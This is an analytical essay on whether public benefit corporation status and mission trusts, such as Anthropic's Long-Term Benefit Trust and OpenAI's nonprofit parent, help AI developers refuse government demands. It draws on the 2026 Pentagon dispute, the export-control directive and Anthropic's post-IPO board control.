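# Whether public benefit structures and mission trusts let AI developers resist state pressure

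## What these structures are, and the forms that government pressure takes

The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. At each company, a body with a public mission, rather than the investors, chooses all or most of the directors. At Anthropic this body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. At OpenAI it is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The term "mission structure" covers both arrangements.

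The two companies presented these arrangements mainly as protection against investors. In 2026 the US government pressed Anthropic over its contract terms, penalised it for declining and ordered it to cut off foreign access to its newest models. A structure meant to hold off shareholders does not necessarily help a board refuse a government, and working out whether it does requires some company law.

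### How an ordinary Delaware company works

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, like most large American companies. Under section 141 of the state's corporation law, a board of directors manages the company or directs those who do. Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any of them without giving a reason. The board hires and fires the senior executives, who run the company's daily operations.

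Courts mostly defer to boards on these decisions. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's guide for general readers, describes the "business judgment rule", under which a judge will not second-guess a decision that the board made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly, so long as most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it. The rule does not protect lawbreaking, because directors may not have a company violate the law to make a profit.

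A government demand usually goes first to the chief executive. A refusal stands only if the board and shareholders allow it, since the board could overrule or replace the chief executive and the shareholders could replace the board. An official whom the chief executive refuses can therefore press the directors or investors instead.

In an ordinary company, directors answer only to investors. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it listed the ways this arrangement ties directors to shareholders. Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and directors often receive part of their pay in stock.

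### What the public benefit corporation changes

The PBC form keeps that chain but changes what directors must take into account. Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation intended to produce a public benefit and to operate responsibly and sustainably. Its charter must name one or more specific benefits. Almost anything could qualify, because a benefit is any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share offering, the company's charter commits it to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for "the long-term benefit of humanity".

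Section 365(a) requires the board to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. It does not weight or rank them. Section 365(b) protects directors by treating a balancing decision as satisfying their duties to the shareholders and the company if the decision is informed and disinterested and at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

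Section 365(c) adds to the protection by providing that owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Where there is no conflict, a failure to balance is not bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter says otherwise. This can protect the directors' own money, because Delaware lets a charter free them from personal damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

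PBC status adds less than one might expect for a board that faces a government. The business judgment rule already protects ordinary directors who turn down a customer, even a very large one, if they can connect the decision to the company's long-run good. PBC directors can also give the public interest itself as their reason. The difference is probably greatest when someone wants to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if its directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to police public debate, his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that turning it down would have breached their duties to shareholders. A public benefit charter is meant to prevent that bind.

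Under section 367, only shareholders who own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is the lesser of 2% and shares worth $2 million. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026, so the second rule now applies to it. At a valuation of $1 trillion, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* had described as possible, 2% of the company would be worth $20 billion, ten thousand times the $2 million holding that a plaintiff now needs.

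Even so, only shareholders can bring this suit, which excludes customers, employees without stock, charities and citizens harmed by the company's products. Under section 365(b), directors also owe these people no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit. Section 366 requires a PBC to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its stated benefit, but the company need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

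Suppose a defence ministry asks for something that the directors think harmful. If they refuse and revenue falls, investors may sue, but section 365(b) should protect directors who informed themselves and had no stake in the outcome. If they comply, the people harmed cannot sue under section 367, and the same protection should cover the directors if a shareholder sues over the harm. PBC law therefore allows directors to refuse but does not require them to. It also does not settle whether refusing or complying serves the public, since a board could sincerely conclude that national defence is the greater benefit.

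### Special voting shares, purpose trusts and controlling nonprofits

Anthropic's founders wanted directors to be accountable to someone for weighing the public interest, not just permitted to weigh it, so they used another part of Delaware law. Section 141(d) allows a charter to give the holders of any class of stock the right to elect one or more directors. Under section 141(k), only that class can then vote those directors out without cause. A single share, even one with no claim on profits, can therefore carry more power over who sits on the board than any amount of ordinary stock.

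Anthropic has two special voting shares. The Trust holds the Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The Class F share gives a company of the seven co-founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote.

The Trust is an unusual holder because it is a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for particular people, the beneficiaries, who can sue them if they do it badly. A purpose trust has an aim instead of beneficiaries. Under the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), such a trust is valid even if its purpose is not charitable and no identifiable person benefits. (The bank Northern Trust notes that Delaware has since modified the statute in its Trust Act 2025.) Someone must still be able to hold the trustees to the purpose, so the trust document can name an enforcer, and a court can appoint one if the document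 does not.

The company and groups of shareholders who have owned enough of it for long enough can enforce Anthropic's Trust. The lawyers who drafted the arrangement, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explain this in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 article on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum. This repeats the pattern of section 367, since the stated purpose is the good of humanity but the right to go to court over it belongs to the company and its investors.

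OpenAI instead puts a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, above OpenAI Group PBC, the company that sells its products. The Foundation has the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, a power that shareholders would otherwise hold. Because a nonprofit has no shareholders and cannot pay out profits to owners, no investor can vote out the Foundation's own board.

Trusts and nonprofits change who can dismiss a board that refuses a government demand, but they don't remove any of the government's powers over the company.

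### What the designers said in 2023

Anthropic's published case for the Trust rests on externalities, the harms or benefits of a deal to people who were not party to it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company but the general public cannot, so ordinary corporate governance serves the public worse as a business's side effects grow. Anthropic expected AI's side effects to be larger than any before, from economic disruption to "fundamental threats to humanity", and laws and social norms had not yet adapted. PBC status let the board consider the public's interests but did not make directors accountable to the public, so the Trust was meant to supply the missing accountability and incentives.

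The examples all show the company under commercial pressure. It thought the trustees might make sure that managers tempted to be first to market still test new models for catastrophic risks, or secure them properly. It did not expect the Trust to intervene in daily business.

Anthropic's announcement mentions government only in passing. Government appears as a future regulator, and two phrases imply it. Anthropic gave "national security risks" as an example of what weapons makers, and AI, can impose on everyone else. It also used the phrase "nation-state level security", which in this field means protection good enough to stop a state's hackers from stealing a model. The announcement does not describe a situation in which a government pressures the company and the board has to decide whether to give way.

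Morley and colleagues also wrote that AI companies did not yet face the outside limits that constrain other powerful technologies, and that the founders wanted a legal design that would commit them to safety while still earning profits for investors. They did not mention resisting a government either. If anything, the concern in both texts is too little government, and the designers built checks inside the company because public ones were missing.

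The Trust's safeguards suggest that its designers were not focused on government pressure. The designers included a failsafe that lets a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and Morley and colleagues explained it as a protection for shareholders against the trustees. A designer worried about governments would have had to ask whether officials could push shareholders into using that clause, and neither of the two public documents raises the possibility. Anthropic did write that the Trust existed because of "extreme events", and that it should be "resilient to end runs while the stakes are high". A government demand could fit both descriptions, and two short documents cannot prove that nobody considered the matter in private.

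### Five forms of state pressure

State pressure means any attempt by a government to change what a company does. It comes in five forms, ordered from the one a company has the most legal freedom to decline to the one it has the least.

1. An informal request. It has no legal force and the company may ignore it. In spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos, a model with dangerous hacking abilities, to 120 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026).
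2. A condition in a contract. The company may turn it down and lose the business. The Pentagon wanted terms that would let it use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", as Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, recounts.
3. A threat, or a punishment for refusing. The government turns some other power against the company to make refusal expensive. After Anthropic declined the Pentagon's terms, the administration designated it a supply-chain risk, a finding that shuts a supplier out of some or all federal contracting.
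4. A binding order. The company may challenge it in court but may not simply ignore it. On 12 June 2026 an export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, its version for the public. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*.
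5. Taking ownership or control. The government acquires the right to make the decision itself. In June 2025 it received a single preferred share in U.S. Steel, with the right to appoint a director, as S&P Global (2025) reported.

These forms of pressure are ranked by their legal force, not by how much they harm the company. A designation that lasts for years could easily do more harm than an order that lasts eighteen days. The ranking helps show where the choice of directors is likely to matter. A company facing a request, a contract term or a punishment can still lawfully refuse, so much depends on who sits on the board and who can remove them. Under a binding order, the board can lawfully only comply or go to court. A government that takes control of the company may replace the board.

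Real episodes can involve more than one form of pressure. According to the White House adviser David Sacks, the June directive began as a request. He said the administration had learned of a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. By his account, Amodei refused and the order followed. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking for cooperation. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat. The accounts differ on how much officials asked before they issued the order, but in both the order came within days of the first warning. When officials can issue an order that quickly, a request from them is legally informal but still puts pressure on the company to comply.

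The text of the directive would help settle some of this, but the government did not publish it when it took effect, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out. Early accounts of its terms relied heavily on Anthropic's description.

In remarks quoted in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), Sacks also accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety, which the company had always said must come first. This argument bears on mission structures in particular because an official can appeal to a company's mission as readily as its directors can. A board that owes a duty to "the long-term benefit of humanity" then has to decide whether the official is right.

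The government's share in U.S. Steel is the same device as Anthropic's Class T share. Both give the holder a say over the board but hardly any financial claim, and Delaware law does not limit such shares to holders with a public-spirited purpose. The government negotiated its share as part of the agreement that let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share also gives the government a say over plant closures, the company's name and the location of its headquarters.

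State ownership of AI developers was still only under discussion in mid-2026. President Trump spoke that June of a "partnership" in the AI revolution, and *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported this as agreement with Senator Bernie Sanders that partial government ownership might be due. Sanders had specifically proposed a national wealth fund that would receive half the share capital of the big AI companies. Owning half of Anthropic's ordinary shares would not by itself let the government elect most of the directors, because that right belongs to the Class T share. However, Congress could pass a law attaching other rights to the government's stake.

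## Four views on whether a mission structure can or should hold off a government

Both mission structures now oversee companies that governments have reason to pressure. Some observers think the structures make it easier for a board to refuse, others that they protect the board only from investors, and others that they make it easier for officials to influence the company. The Pentagon's leaders and their supporters hold a fourth view, that a private board should not overrule an elected government on lawful uses of AI, however well its structure works.

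Much of this debate began with narrower questions. Law professors who study these structures tend to ask whether they can withstand investors. In the November 2026 podcast *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, for example, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discussed what would make safety commitments last when they reduce profit. Officials and commentators mostly argue about one dispute. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the administration designated the company a supply-chain risk. Some of these arguments are stronger than others when extended to mission structures and governments in general.

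### The case that it helps a board refuse

Refusing a government usually costs money, and PBC directors may give up a great deal of it. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) points out that Delaware law does not rank the interests directors must balance, so a board could give profit a weight of a third, or a fifth. OpenAI's charter goes further and requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security matters. Fried and Reiter, who criticize these structures, present this freedom to discount profit as a danger to investors. It also protects a board that wants to turn down a defence ministry, though at OpenAI someone would first have to decide whether a military contract is a safety and security matter.

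Officials can also put pressure on a company's investors. Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, is a Pentagon contractor, as the analyst Ben Thompson noted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. Amazon also told the government about the jailbreak that led to the June export controls, according to Masnick (2026), on the technology site Techdirt. In an ordinary company, a large shareholder with that much government business could help vote out a board that resisted the government. At Anthropic, Amazon has no vote on the four of seven directors whom the Trust elects.

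A large enough supermajority of shareholders could still use the failsafe to change the Trust. Fried and Reiter doubt that investors would do so while humanity was in real danger, partly because they would fear public criticism or government intervention. That seems right when the dispute is about profit, but when the government wants the refusal reversed, fear of intervention would push investors towards using the failsafe.

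A company that has publicly promised to put safety first may also lose business if it gives way. Alison Taylor of New York University's Stern business school, quoted in ImpactAlpha's *In a dangerous world, impact investors look for the alpha*, credited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with understanding that trustworthiness is the company's biggest long-term advantage. The public reaction to the dispute gives her some support. Suzanne Nossel, in *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*, reports that Claude became the most-downloaded free app in Apple's American store, while uninstalls rose by nearly 300% for OpenAI, which had taken over the Pentagon business. But customers were rewarding Anthropic's refusal, probably with little thought for who holds its Class T share, and OpenAI signed with the Pentagon despite having a mission structure of its own.

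Some investors applauded as well. Mike Kubzansky of Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, told ImpactAlpha that holding the line under government pressure was "our investment thesis in action". But Omidyar and two foundations had together invested $5 million in Anthropic, which was worth $380 billion by the time of the dispute, so their approval is weak evidence of how the large investors would vote.

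TPM's *Anthropic’s Fight With the Pentagon* adds the moral argument that companies owe their responsibilities to the whole constitutional order more than to any one administration, and have a duty to resist autocratic demands. That duty would fall on every company, whatever its legal form, but a mission structure might make it easier to carry out. The article's writer, who also wrote *Corporations and Persons*, a book on the theory of the firm, told a sceptical reader that the widespread belief that firms only ever act for profit makes it harder for business leaders to take a moral stand. A charter that names another purpose at least contradicts that belief.

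### The case that it guards only against investors

A government can hurt a company without any shareholder votes by cancelling contracts, telling other contractors not to work with it, or restricting exports. The June export-control directive would have bound Anthropic no matter who had elected its directors.

In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Kat Duffy, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, looked at what a supplier can do if the government breaks the limits in a contract. OpenAI said it could terminate the contract, in a Q&A released the day after it announced its Pentagon deal. Duffy saw no other way for the company to enforce its terms. Anthropic had assumed that it was equally free to walk away, and the government punished it for doing so.

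Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, punished Anthropic through other companies by announcing that no one doing business with the military could do any commercial business with it. Thompson noted that this would have cut Anthropic off from the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Thompson and Duffy both thought the law did not let Hegseth go that far, but Duffy also reported that several defence contractors had already begun moving to other suppliers. Sergey, a blogger, concluded in *Questioning Power* that a company paralysed for three years has dropped out of the AI race even if it then wins in court.

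A right to refuse is therefore useful only to the extent that the company can survive the consequences. Rohan Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, makes a similar point about safety delays. He advises boards to work out in advance how a 90-day pause would affect computing bills, customer obligations and cash. Sharma was concerned with missed revenue targets, but a board expecting government pressure could run the same exercise for a much longer pause.

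The usual academic criticism of mission structures also applies to state pressure. As Fried and Reiter summarise it, the people guarding the mission will give in to economic pressure because the company has to raise money, keep its partners and placate founders and employees who hold stock. Tallarita wrote in 2023 that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". A Harvard Law Review chapter, *Developments in the Law*, calls this tendency "amoral drift" and suggests that the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic may be poorly equipped to ensure safety. Officials who cut a company's revenue increase all these pressures at once, so they can influence directors whom investors cannot remove.

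Fried and Reiter's main example involved governments, although they did not choose it for that reason. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Several US states sold Unilever securities, an activist investor became involved, and lawsuits followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. Because Unilever faced several pressures at once, nobody can say how much the states' divestment contributed. But the board's power over the mission did not stop Unilever from undoing the board's decision.

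Directors who are free to refuse a government are also free to comply. Fried and Reiter note that Anthropic's trustees, and the directors they appoint, could choose to put investors first. Nossel, a former head of the free-expression group PEN America, found signs of such flexibility before the dispute. Anthropic's public policy bars uses such as weapons design, but the company says in its own lawsuit that several of these limits do not apply when Claude serves the military. Days before the Pentagon's deadline, it also relaxed its rules on when it may release a model, explaining, in words quoted by ImpactAlpha, that policy had shifted towards "AI competitiveness and economic growth". The same Trust was in place when Anthropic made the military exemptions, relaxed its release rules and refused the Pentagon.

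Thompson thought the outcome more or less inevitable. If AI is as powerful as Amodei says, comparable to nuclear weapons, then no state will tolerate a company that claims final authority over its use. In Thompson's view, Anthropic must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy it or remove Amodei. A mission structure could make it harder to remove Amodei through the shareholders, but it could do little to stop the government from destroying the company.

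Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, replied that Thompson had gone from predicting what powerful actors do to telling people to accept it. He also doubted Thompson's theory because a government afraid of privately owned superweapons would regulate the whole industry and ask Congress for new laws, whereas this one had punished a single company over contract terms. And he thought Anthropic had a good chance in court, where a win would protect other AI companies too. A good chance in court answers the charge that refusing is futile, but it is less of an argument for mission structures, since an ordinary corporation can sue the government just as well.

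Even a successful refusal may change little outside the company. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to rush into any profitable business that a company with them gives up. The Pentagon's replacement, however, was OpenAI, which also has guardians.

### The case that it makes capture easier

Political capture means that a governing faction decides how a company builds or uses its AI, whoever formally owns the company. Winning over a few trustees might avoid the huge expense and the attention that would come with buying control of a company as large as Anthropic.

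Jacob Davis comes close to this argument in Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026). Four trustees elect most of Anthropic's board, and one of them, Richard Fontaine, runs the Center for a New American Security, an influential think tank. Davis sees this as a merging of Anthropic, the effective altruism movement and the national security establishment, which got a trustee's seat without having to buy the company. Anthropic's description of the Trust lists national security among the fields in which trustees should have expertise.

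The Trust's rules add to the worry because trustees serve one-year terms and the serving trustees choose their successors (Morley and colleagues, 2023). The Trust has at most five members, so a single appointment changes a large part of it. In July 2026 the trustees added Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. In October they added the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The public did not vote on either appointment. A faction with a friendly majority among the trustees could in principle keep appointing people it liked.

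Fried and Reiter call people in this position "agents without principals" because they answer only to themselves. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), law professor Kevin Frazier calls choosing five people for such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The pool of candidates also looks small, since Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026.

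Anthropic (2026), by contrast, stresses the trustees' independence from its management and investors. A trustee who owns no shares loses no money when the company loses a contract. Officials would have to apply pressure in other ways, such as through the trustee's reputation, future appointments or the institution he or she runs, and financial independence does not protect against that.

Fontaine was already a trustee in January 2026, according to Fried and Reiter, and Anthropic refused the Pentagon the next month. His presence therefore did not prevent a refusal, although outsiders cannot tell from this whether the trustees had any part in the decision. Davis could reply that a shared outlook would show up in the demands a company never thinks of refusing. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it supported every lawful national security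 use of AI except the two in dispute.

The comparison with ordinary companies weakens the argument, because they also have small boards. If a founder holds most of the votes, a government has only one person to pressure, rather than five trustees. Davis also describes a professional community that outlasts any one administration, and a president at odds with that community would gain little from the community's seat on the Trust.

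Officials have a different way to influence OpenAI, because charities answer to state attorneys general. Fried told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreement should its structure get in the way of a share offering. His comment was about investors, but a company that may need a favour from officials has a reason to stay on good terms with them, and that could affect how it answers their other requests. A president would find this influence hard to use, because state attorneys general do not answer to the president. The attorneys general may not use it much either, since Fried and Reiter suspect that they lack the will, the means or the political clout to supervise OpenAI effectively.

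### The case for deferring to elected officials

President Trump wrote in a post, quoted by Common Dreams, that the decision about how the military fights belongs to the commander-in-chief. The Daily Wire's *Pentagon Moves To Blacklist AI Company In Escalating National Security Clash* reported that Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. According to Compact, he contrasted the president and the American people with "unelected tech executives".

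Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made the argument in legal terms. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), he said he would not let one company set policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". On this view, Congress has already decided what the military may do, and a supplier that sets tighter limits is making law without having been elected.

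Michael told DefenseScoop that the military wanted guardrails, but ones suited to its own lawful work. According to Pirate Wires, he complained that Anthropic wanted to decide cases outside its terms itself, and that he could not foresee every exception a department of three million people might need. Hegseth likewise told Amodei that he would not let a company object to individual uses, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

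Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, argued that even harmless-sounding contract terms cause problems. Suppose a contract allows autonomous systems only for defence. Someone must decide what counts as autonomous, and whether protecting a ship during an attack is defensive. Whoever interprets the contract is therefore making decisions about war. In an interview with the New York Post, reported by Fortune (2026), Luckey said that such decisions should stay "in the hands of the people", meaning the elected government.

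Michael also objected to the model itself. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which sets out the values it wants the model to have. In Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*, Michael complained of a company's policy preferences being "baked into the model". A buyer can negotiate over a contract term much more easily than over a disposition that the seller has trained into the product.

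A mission structure makes all this worse from the Pentagon's point of view. Thompson used Amodei as a stand-in for Anthropic's management and board, none of whom the public elects. The trustees are even further from public control, since they pick their own successors and ordinary citizens cannot sue them over the mission. Someone who values democratic control might object to the same insulation that would help a board refuse the government's demands.

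### What a company may decline to sell

The most direct reply is that a company may choose its customers. Wiblin accepts that a defence department might reasonably prefer a supplier with fewer conditions, and could end the contract for that reason, but he objects to what came after. He thinks Luckey's appeal to democracy confuses elected leaders' control over the armed forces with an obligation on private citizens to work on whatever those leaders want. He says undemocratic states are the ones that don't let people refuse.

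Wiblin also answers a charge of hypocrisy from the investor Marc Andreessen, who said that everyone who once wanted government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin replies that a person can want the fire chief to have the power to close streets and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes.

A company's refusal comes closer to a veto when the government has fewer alternatives to buy. Axios reported that Claude was then the only AI model in use for the military's most sensitive work, so Anthropic's terms carried unusual weight. But Wiblin notes that the contract did not let the company cut the military off suddenly, and Amodei had offered to help move the work to another supplier. OpenAI announced a deal the same day that Hegseth announced the designation. On these facts, Anthropic could make the Pentagon's work slower and more expensive, but this was far from controlling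 military policy. The Pentagon's argument would be much stronger against a company whose product nobody else could match.

Anthropic also gave different reasons for its two refusals. On autonomous weapons, Amodei said mainly that current models were not reliable enough, and he offered to help improve them. A manufacturer that says its product is unfit for a purpose is not really taking a decision away from Congress. On mass surveillance, he appealed to democratic values, which is the kind of political judgement the Pentagon wants to make itself. Nossel finds the company unclear about how much of its objection is principle and how much is prudence, and she expects that a better model might one day be used for what Anthropic now refuses.

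Much then depends on what "lawful" means. Amodei pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Congress never decided whether it wanted this, because it wasn't possible on such a scale when the law took shape. Thompson agreed that the surveillance worries were serious, and recalled that the National Security Agency had been "aggressive and creative" in interpreting the law. Until a court rules, "all lawful uses" means whatever the government's lawyers think is lawful. Michael answered in CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud* that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing".

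Thompson's remedy was new legislation and stronger oversight, and the two sides are closer on this than their language suggests. Compact quotes Amodei as saying that Congress should act but "doesn't move fast". Duffy writes that a company's terms of service should not set the legal limits on AI in war or surveillance. She blames Congress for leaving the matter to "some men in a room", with no democratic input. As of late February, Congress's main contribution had been a letter from four senators asking both sides to keep talking.

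The public supports the Pentagon less than its appeals to the people imply. Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to back AI companies' limits on military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. But the poll has no legal force, and supporting a particular limit does not mean agreeing that five trustees should have power over it.

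The argument from democracy weakens when the government breaks the law, because an official's claim to obedience rests on legal authority. Duffy doubted that either statute available to Hegseth authorised him to demand that other companies stop dealing with Anthropic. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* reported that a federal judge later called the blacklisting retaliation. But a law professor with a role at the Federal Trade Commission, writing in Fortune (2026), noted that in May another court was still letting the designation stand while the parties made their arguments. The professor thought it was new for a technology company to use the First Amendment to defend a decision that protected the public, as Anthropic was doing, since such companies had long used it to avoid accountability.

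Unlawful punishment does not make the original request unlawful, though. The Pentagon could have been wrong to blacklist Anthropic and still right that elected officials should set military policy, but it could not then claim that Anthropic had to comply. A board has a good answer to the charge of usurping power if it declines to sell, accepts the loss of the contract and leaves the government free to buy elsewhere. Its answer is much weaker, whoever appointed it, if it sells the product and then claims an ongoing right to approve operations.

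*Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) argues for repairing democratic institutions instead of trusting either side. Nossel also warns against relying on individual executives as a last line of defence. Neither position rules out mission structures as a stopgap, but both imply that Congress should still act even if such a structure works well.

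### Where the disagreement turns on facts

Evidence will not settle whether a private board ought to refuse a government's demands. Whether a mission structure helps the board refuse is easier to resolve, and people who disagree about that differ on four factual questions.

A mission structure's ability to resist a government depends partly on who can reverse the board's refusal. If investors, founders or state officials can overturn the decision or replace the people who made it, the structure protects less than its voting rules suggest, and whoever holds that power becomes the natural target for government pressure.

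Another is what the law permits, and in particular how many of its important demands a government can turn into binding orders.

Faced with government pressure, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February but shut off its models under the June directive. It would help to know whether the trustees influenced either decision, or whether Amodei and his colleagues would have done the same with an ordinary board.

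The hardest question to answer is whether legal form helps explain why some companies resist governments. Companies without a mission structure may also have refused governments, and companies with one may have given way. Anthropic and OpenAI both had mission structures in February 2026, when one lost the Pentagon's business and the other took it on the same day.

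## Who controls Anthropic's board, and who could reverse a refusal

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 under a new charter that gave the founders a special voting share alongside the Trust's. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the offering had closed and investors had bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. Those investors own part of the company, but the Trust and the founders choose its board.

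### Who elects the seven directors

The Trust fills four of the board's seven seats through its Class T share, and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. The founders' Class F share limits all Class A shares together to 49.9% of that vote, however many the company issues. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

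The company that holds the Class F share belongs to Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), they decide by majority how to vote the share, so any four of them can choose three directors. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders also own Class A stock, which limits how much outside investors gain from a deadlock. By Lichtenberg's figures, the founders have about 240 million shares each, or nearly 1.7 billion in total, about 1.5 times as many as investors bought in the offering.

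The Trust may not have sole control of a board majority. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), drawing on the final prospectus, notes that one of the Trust's four seats requires additional approval. If that approval has to come from outside the Trust, the trustees alone control only three seats, one short of a majority. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last amended prospectus before the listing, leaves room for such an exception by stating that the Trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove these directors.

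*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, groups the directors as of 7 October by who had elected them. The Trust had elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Trump White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic did not announce that the Trust had chosen Liddell; loops worked it out by elimination. The Trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. Since Anthropic's stock market listing, the general vote has covered all three of those seats.

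Accounts differ on when the Trust gained its majority, partly because the Trust can have the right to elect four directors without having four in office. In 2023, Morley and colleagues described a right to elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Zinner dates the right to elect four to February 2026, under the charter Anthropic had as a private company. Kahn wrote in October that the Trust would "eventually" elect a majority, but that was already out of date. If loops has attributed the seats correctly, the Trust's directors became a majority in office only in April, when Narasimhan joined, and lost that majority in May, when Kreps left.

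When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February, Narasimhan had not yet joined the board, so directors elected by the Trust held at most half of the seats. A Trust-elected majority therefore could not have been responsible for the refusal, although the trustees may have influenced it in other ways.

The chief executive also has more power while the seat is empty. With six directors, the board can split three against three. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei could then side with the other two directors the Trust did not elect and outvote the three it did. If the listing charter kept this rule, the Trust does not have a working majority until it fills the seat.

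### What investors and employees can do

According to Zinner, Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, before a slight dilution from the underwriters' extra shares. Both hold Class N stock, which has the same claim on profits as Class A stock but no vote except where the law requires one. If every share carried one vote, the two companies would together have 28% of the votes, and they could control board elections with allies holding about another 22%. Officials could then press the board through the two companies.

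Amazon's Class N stock generally converts to voting Class A stock only when Amazon sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon generally cannot gain votes by converting its shares.

Investors who supply Anthropic have other means of influence. In a private sale alongside the listing, Anthropic sold Class N stock to Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. Five of the seven already supply it with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner puts the company's commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026.

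The listing and private sale brought in about $117 billion after fees, so Anthropic could pay a year of those bills even if revenue fell sharply. But money would not help much if the government ordered a supplier to stop delivering. Zinner also cautions that these contract rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic.

Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E stock, which carries no claim on profits. According to the amended prospectus, its holders vote only on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections. Employees therefore cannot use this stock to vote in ordinary board elections, but they may have a say over changes to the structure itself.

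### What happens when the founders leave

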